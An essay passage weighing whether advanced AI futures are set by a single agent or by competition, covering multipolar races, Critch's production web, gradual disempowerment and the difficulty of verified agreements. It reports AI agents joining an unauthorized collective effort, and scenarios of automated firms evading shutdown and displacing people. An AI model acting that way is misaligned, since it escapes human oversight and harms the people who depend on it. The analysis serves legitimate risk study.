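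Instead of a single AI that takes over, Goertzel favours the idea of a *global brain*, a network of people, specialised programs and early general AIs that becomes superintelligent as a whole. He asks whether it makes sense to talk about such a network's utility function. He also reports a difficulty raised by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, that either the network holds back its machines to keep them in balance with the people, or the machines end up doing almost all of the thinking. Goertzel answers that humans haven't made ants or bacteria obsolete. This comparison offers some reassurance that people would survive, but very little that they would influence the network's choices, because ants have little influence over what humans do.

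Goertzel notes that Bostrom thinks future superintelligences will quite possibly fuse into a distributed but fairly unified network. The two men disagree less about unity than about whether such a network would have a goal.

### Is every intelligence a society?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say that the future is almost certainly not one enormous mind improving itself. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy made possible institutions that held more knowledge than any one member. For example, a Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand what the accounts did for the economy.

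They find the same pattern inside AI models. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' reasoning resembled a debate in which different perspectives questioned and corrected each other. Prompting and amplifying this conversation helped the researchers show that it contributed to the models' accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, and this behaviour increases even when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

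That result is about how machines reason, but a Society of Mind can still make a single choice, just as a model that debates with itself still gives one answer.

Evans and colleagues have better evidence from how AI agents now work. An agent with a difficult task can start new copies of itself, give them different parts of the task, and combine the results. Each copy can do the same. The researchers expect hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, to interact with eight billion people, so that intelligence grows "like a city". They want institutions to govern this world the way courts govern disputes. A court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. AI systems with different values could check one another.

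Their comparison to the major transitions in evolution also supports the opposite conclusion, because several of those transitions turned many individuals into one. The cells in a human body descend from organisms that lived separately, and they now live and die for the sake of the whole. The researchers themselves say that a corporation or state can act with a collective agency that none of its members fully controls. So a society of a trillion agents might behave like a single body or like a city of people with different plans.

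### Would copies with the same goal act as one?

The best reason to expect something like a single mind is that software can be copied. People disagree partly because each has a different life to protect. A million copies of an AI whose goal is to have as many park benches as possible would all share that goal, and none would have a reason to care which copy builds the benches. An observer could treat them as one agent in a million places.

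Whether two copies of a machine would agree depends on what their goal refers to. They agree if both want there to be more benches, but if each wants to be the one sitting on the bench, they conflict even though their goals are identical. Human desires are often about oneself in this way, so two copies of a person might soon disagree over who gets the house.

Even copies that agree completely have to coordinate. Suppose ten of them face ten urgent tasks and can't communicate, so each picks a task at random. The chance that nobody picks a given task is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so on average between three and four tasks go undone. If the copies reason in exactly the same way from the same information and can't pick at random, they may all choose the same task and leave the other nine undone. Copies with the same goal can also fail because their information differs, just as two crews digging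 a canal from opposite ends can miss each other if their maps differ. Good communication would solve most of these problems, but copies that learn different things for long enough may come to want different things.

In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined a single effort that nobody had authorized. Whether to count those 700 as one agent or many depends on what an observer wants to predict.

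Statisticians have a way of measuring how far a group behaves like a smaller number of independent individuals. If r is the average correlation between the choices of any two members, and all the members' choices vary equally, then the average of n choices is as variable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the choices of 1,200 agents are uncorrelated, the effective number of independent agents is 1,200. A correlation of only 0.01 reduces it to about 92, a correlation of 0.1 to about 10, and a perfect correlation to 1. Agents built from the same model would presumably make correlated choices, so a large population of them could be much less diverse than it looks, and their individual differences might not cancel out.

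But agents can make the same choice without acting together, as people on a street do when they all put up umbrellas at the same moment. The adaptation test from earlier is more useful here than correlation. If some agents changed what they were doing because others had already done it, the group was adjusting its behaviour towards a common result and counts, to that extent, as one agent. If each did only what it would have done alone, they were 700 separate agents making similar choices. Either way, the roughly 500 that did not join make it hard to treat all 1,200 as a single chooser.

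Minds with different goals can also act as one by agreement. Suppose one superintelligence wants park benches, another wants libraries, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of all resources. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better to accept half. If they make a binding treaty to divide the universe equally, they form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although neither has conquered the other or changed its goals. A forecaster should then expect half the universe's resources to go to benches and half to libraries.

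Yudkowsky's additions to Hanson's list included the ability to make and keep such agreements. This may be the hardest part, because each side has to be able to check that the other is keeping its word. The two sides also have to agree roughly on who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent from fighting, more than the half it would get from the treaty, so both may choose war.

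## Could superhuman capability shape the future without anyone choosing the outcome?

If two superintelligences go to war because each overrates its chances, both end up with less than a treaty would have given them. Neither chose that result, though both chose to fight. Several writers think much of the future could come about this way, even if it contains minds far more capable than ours, and at least one thought this had already happened.

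### Markets and firms as superhuman intelligences

In the 1998 exchange among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that "as far as superhuman accomplishments and beings go the Singularity happened already". He credited language, money, writing and law, which let people form large, long-lasting firms that can reorganise themselves.

Sullivan compared rich countries to science fiction civilisations that make goods others can't copy, even when they understand them, because only one region of space has physics that allows such complex organisation. He thought rich countries' advantage was cultural. Their people are much like people elsewhere, but widespread literacy, secure property, contracts that people generally keep and a working price system let them take on projects that no one person can fully understand.

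*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of buying coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all have to do their part, mostly out of self-interest. None of them could do the whole job alone, and none has a plan for it. Judged only by results, the coffee market is more capable than any person.

The coffee market is not a superhuman intelligence that makes choices. A firm has directors who choose, but the market has none. If the harvest fails, the price rises and people drink less, but nobody decides how much less coffee the world should drink.

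Sullivan's claim also stretches the word "Singularity", since firms and markets have so far depended on human minds. He then asked what would change if people could link their brains directly, and answered, "Everything and not very much." Individuals might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income. He seems to have meant this lightly, but a market that works without anyone in charge might keep working, by economic measures, after it had stopped being good for people.

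### What outgrows what

Bostrom, best known for describing a future chosen by a superintelligence, has also described futures that nobody chooses. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, he imagines a population of minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of what they earn on things people value for their own sake, such as humour and music. Those that spend everything on work and making more copies eventually make up nearly the whole population. In another version, minds hand over one function after another to efficient specialised programs, until nothing conscious is left. He later used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for such a civilisation, which would be rich and growing but have nobody there to enjoy it.

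A small difference in growth is enough. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on music and grows by 9 per cent. After t years, the first group is richer than the second by a factor of:

(1.10 / 1.09)^t

The factor is about 2.5 after one century and about 96 after five. By then the music lovers own roughly 1 per cent of everything, even though nobody in either group wanted music to become rare.

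The music lovers are still getting richer in absolute terms. They suffer only when they need something scarce, such as land or energy, and the others can outbid them for it. A patient music lover could grow as fast as anyone by reinvesting everything now and holding the concerts later, though it would have to keep postponing them for as long as the competition lasted. This kind of selection removes spending on music, but agents that can wait may still want it. Bostrom's mechanism therefore works best on minds that don't plan far ahead or can't trust their future copies to keep to the plan. Superhuman minds with stable goals might be able to plan that far and trust their copies.

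### A race that nobody wants

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a more general mechanism, the *multipolar trap*, in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Once some do so, the rest have to follow or lose, and in the end everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. He takes his answer from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, which names Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. Alexander doesn't believe that a demon is responsible, but he thinks that giving the system a name and a will makes it easier to notice that it has neither a mind nor a plan.

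Even two players can get trapped in an outcome that neither wants. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or race, and that the numbers represent how good each result is for them.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B goes slowly, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had gone slowly.

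Each company represents all four outcomes, ranks them and acts for the sake of the results, so each passes the earlier tests for an agent. Both may even foresee the exact outcome. But A can choose only a row of the table and B only a column, so neither can choose the outcome, which is a single cell. They end up in the cell that both rank third.

Making the companies more intelligent wouldn't change this by itself. A smarter A would only be more certain that racing was its best move. Their long-term goals also matter little. A and B could want very different futures, but as long as each ranks the four outcomes in this order, a forecaster can predict a race from the table without knowing what those futures are.

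One of Alexander's examples, a lake full of fish farms, shows what happens with more players. Suppose there are 1,000 farms, and the waste from each costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If everybody filters, each farm pays $300. If nobody does, each loses $1,000. But a farmer who switches off one filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so a thousand separate owners will tend to ruin the lake. An owner with more than 300 of the farms, even one just as greedy as the small farmers, would keep the filters running, because each filter would save that owner more than $300. Whether the lake stays clean therefore depends on how the decisions are divided among owners, as well as on what those owners want.

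Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. On this view, niceness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. The race table allows a rough check. Suppose each company gives its own result a weight of 0.95 and the other's a weight of 0.05. If B goes slowly, A scores 3 by going slowly too, and this much by racing:

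0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85

So A still races, and would stop only if it gave B's result a weight of at least a third. If a lone racer got 3.1 instead of 4, a weight of 0.05 would be just enough to stop A, because racing would then score 2.995. Even then, each company would race if it expected the other to. A little concern for the other company can prevent a race when racing alone brings only a slight gain, but a company that expects enormous power from the first superhuman AI will expect a much larger gain.

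### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

The race has two named players, but in a larger economy it may not matter who the players are. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) introduces the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that tends to happen no matter which agents carry out its steps. Its example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different moments, but the group still arrives. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep just one person away from the restaurant.

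Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the idea, says that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles explain an outcome better than particular agents do. To understand such a case, one should first look at whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, and then at what any one firm might do.

Critch's main illustration is a story about a *production web*:

1. Companies sell software that does managers' work.
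2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all firms automate their decisions.
3. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with each other, in mining, construction and manufacturing, until together they need nothing from outside.
4. They sell people a great wealth of cheap goods, so courts and regulators struggle to show that anyone has suffered harm.
5. People eventually realise that the firms are pursuing something other than human welfare, but by then they depend on them and can't shut them down.
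6. The firms use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

He then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original story the companies abandoned banks for digital currencies. Some countries demand detailed reports from the firms, but others relax their rules to attract business, and the strict countries either do the same or lose importance.

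Simple probability explains part of this robustness. Suppose 100 companies decide independently whether to hand their management over to software, and each has a 95 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain that at least one company will do it without knowing which. Competition explains the rest, because the first company's success makes it harder for the others to keep refusing.

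Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world moving towards faster production by eliminating whatever is slower. The loop works like a thermostat, and he warns against treating it as an agent. He also thinks some competitive processes are good, and endorses a proposal for companies to compete at finding better ways to regulate AI.

The same idea applies to faster events. In his "flash war", two countries each build systems to detect an attack and promise to annihilate the other if it attacks. One system malfunctions, and everybody dies. In one version, software launches the weapons automatically. In another, officers launch them under instructions to act on the system's reports. Better detectors would make this less likely, but the policy of deterring threats with threats is a cause of the disaster in both versions.

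Readers disagreed about the essay. One, who has everyone he mentors study it, thought it assumed too much efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against a firm that automates everything. Another accepted that the essay showed that structural problems are possible, but thought the biggest problems involved agency and that the essay distracted from them.

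The first criticism seems right about the story's speed, but less damaging to its direction. A state-owned railway can ignore its competitors for decades, but probably not if they become a hundred times more productive. The second criticism is harder to answer. Critch says the firms' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, shaped by training to produce profitable business practices. So the firms' objectives don't quite match their owners', and a critic can say that this mismatch, rather than competition, kills everyone.

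### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit and colleagues try to make the argument without that assumption. They think people could lose control of the world even if each AI system does what its users ask and none ever tries to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what people want, and applies the word to societies as well as machines. It argues that economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of these systems can work without human labour and thought. It treats the second reason as more important, and as easier to miss because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need human labour and thought.

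| System | Why it has to serve people now | What changes if AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers earn wages and spend them on what they want | Firms need fewer workers, and people have less to spend |
| Culture | Ideas need human hosts, so those that badly harm their hosts tend to die out with them | AI systems can create and spread ideas that do people no good |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do the policing and fighting |

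In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could do the more complicated tasks too. The change can come sooner if people expect it, because fewer of them train for a job they think AI will soon do, and employers then have more reason to use AI.

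A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens and tends to pay less attention to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every government in this position and also supply a police force that never refuses an order.

Their clearest case from culture has already happened, though the harm was small. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Fascinated users posted their conversations online, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now easily fall into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Nobody planned this. Sydney spread because it was easy for machines to reproduce and interesting to people. But AI companies noticed, and they now usually adjust their products to prevent the behaviour, which has partly stopped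 the spread.

Stopping the larger process would be harder, because fixing one system can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the profits to pay everybody an income. This solves the economic problem, but people now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Companies that gain from automation can also spend profits on lobbying and advertising in favour of it.

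Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live well and may even grow richer, but a shrinking share of the economy responds to what they want. In the worse one, they can't afford necessities, because AI systems use land and energy more profitably. The music lovers above are in the milder position until resources run short, and then in the worse one. *Gradual Disempowerment* stresses that this could happen without any agentic action by AI systems, simply through "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". A later taxonomy, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one.

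### What critics dispute

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and also Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had suggested that small harms caused by AI might accumulate until some event triggered a collapse. It objects that such accounts assume, whether or not they say so, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power.

The objection matters because the implicit sort of steering depends on whether people are still needed, and even a small remaining need can make a large difference. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their own argument with a simplified model in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If progress stopped while wages were still rising, people would be better off than before. The gradual story holds only if AI replaces almost all human work, but progress doesn't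 have to be steady. A twenty-year pause followed by full automation would lead to the same outcome unless people used the pause to change something.

Commenters on Critch's essay questioned who would lose, pointing out that an automated firm could act entirely in its shareholders' interests and still compete as well as any other. It would trade with the rest of the production web and pass the profits on to its shareholders. If every firm did this, it is hard to see when the economy would start to harm its owners.

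Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer from an essay by Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the important assets when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital may not protect anyone during very rapid growth. They also doubt that people could effectively oversee AI labour once it became fast and complex enough.

The comparison with the aristocrats supports the milder degree of disempowerment better than the worse one, since losing power to manufacturers is much less severe than starving. It also concerns people who owned the wrong things, whereas a shareholder could own a little of everything. The objection from loyal firms is persuasive for people who own shares and can enforce their rights, but much less so for somebody who owns nothing and whose labour nobody needs. That person depends on the owners' generosity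 or on the state, so the argument about states matters most. The evidence on states is mixed. Norway discovered large amounts of oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work.

### Could cleverer agents agree to stop?

The obvious reply to all these stories is that superhuman agents would see the trap and make a deal. In the race table, two such agents would notice that they could each get 3 if both went slowly, and they would sign a binding agreement to do so. If superhuman minds are much better than people at reaching such agreements, agentless processes might end with the human era.

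A better understanding of the payoffs might sometimes be enough to prevent a race. Suppose both racers came to believe that whoever raced alone would build a machine it couldn't control, and get a payoff of 0 instead of 4. Then neither would race if it expected the other to go slowly. Critch mentions policy work that found industries have also had races to the top, where competitors raise their safety standards. But when the gains from cheating are real, agreement requires at least three things that intelligence doesn't guarantee.

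The first is **verification**. Suppose B can detect A's racing early enough to race as well, in which case A gets 2 instead of 4. If B has a probability q of detecting it, A can expect this from cheating:

2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q

Cheating is no better for A than complying when this is no more than 3, so B has to catch A at least half the time. A superhuman inspector would presumably be very good at finding hidden computers, but a superhuman cheat would have hidden them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missile silos partly because satellites could count them, but software is much easier to hide.

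The agents also need **commitment**, a reason to keep their promises when they would gain by breaking them. People often keep promises because they will deal with each other again. Suppose that each round of the race is followed by another with probability d, and that if either side cheats, both race from then on. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile when d is at least one half. A race to superhuman AI could easily fail this condition, because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, leaving no later rounds in which the loser could retaliate.

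Software may be better than people at making enforceable agreements. Two programs could show each other their code, or jointly build a third that they both trusted to enforce the agreement. This is the best reason to expect superhuman agents to do better than governments. It still depends on verification, since a program that shows honest code may have a dishonest copy running elsewhere.

The **number of parties** matters as well. If each party independently keeps its word with probability 0.99, two parties both keep it about 98 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them keep it falls to about 37 per cent with 100 parties and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. One cheat may do little harm on a lake with a thousand fish farms, but may ruin the agreement for everyone in a race where the winner takes everything.

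Even a successful agreement between automated organisations may fail to protect people. In the fastest version of Critch's production web, such organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Three of them avoid a war by dividing the planet, and the space above it, into three conical sectors, a kind of coordination that human empires have often failed to achieve. But each then expands as fast as it can within its own sector, in case the others attack later, and humanity dies out. The agreement settled the borders, which the three organisations cared about, but did not limit the rest of their competition.

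The possible remedies have a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI profits and limiting what AI may own or decide, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps unless countries adopt them together. If only some countries gave up the economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be in the countries where people had the least influence. Alexander considers an authoritarian state that suppresses harmful competition at home, and concludes that it would probably lose to less restrained rivals abroad. He hopes instead for a "Gardener", an entity strong enough to end the competition and devoted to human values. Such an entity would be a singleton, so he proposes replacing the agentless process with an agent that chooses the outcome.

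### When do the two pictures disagree?

Critch gives two explanations of the same extinction. In one, many agents each played a significant part, but none was primarily responsible. In the other, competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from control, and then from existence. He thinks the two explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are. This seems right for the race table. "Each company preferred to race" and "the payoffs led to a race" describe the same events at different levels, and anyone who knows the payoffs will predict the same result from either.

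A future decided by one agent and a future determined by competition would respond differently to the same change. If the most capable agent wanted libraries instead of park benches, and the competition around it stayed the same, a world decided by that agent would fill with libraries. In a world determined by competition, some other agent would take over its role and the outcome would be much the same. Changing the rules while leaving every agent's goals alone, for instance by giving each side a reliable way to inspect the other, could completely change a competitive world. It would hardly affect the plans of a singleton, which has nobody to inspect.

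Outside observers could find some evidence of whether competition or someone's choice was shaping the outcome. If the leading AI company stopped selling a profitable but dangerous product and its rivals replaced it within a month, that would suggest competition was. If the product stayed off the market for years although others could easily have made it, someone's choice or an agreement was evidently keeping it off. Over a longer period, valuable resources that nobody uses would also suggest a choice, because strong competition leaves few of them. A single authority could leave a star's light uncollected for a million years for aesthetic reasons.

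The two pictures can also be true at different times. A race that nobody controls might end with one winner, whose choices then settle everything else. A forecaster would first need to study the race, because it determines which agent wins and therefore which goals matter afterwards. If the winner's makers cut corners to win, it might not have the goals they would have given it with more time.
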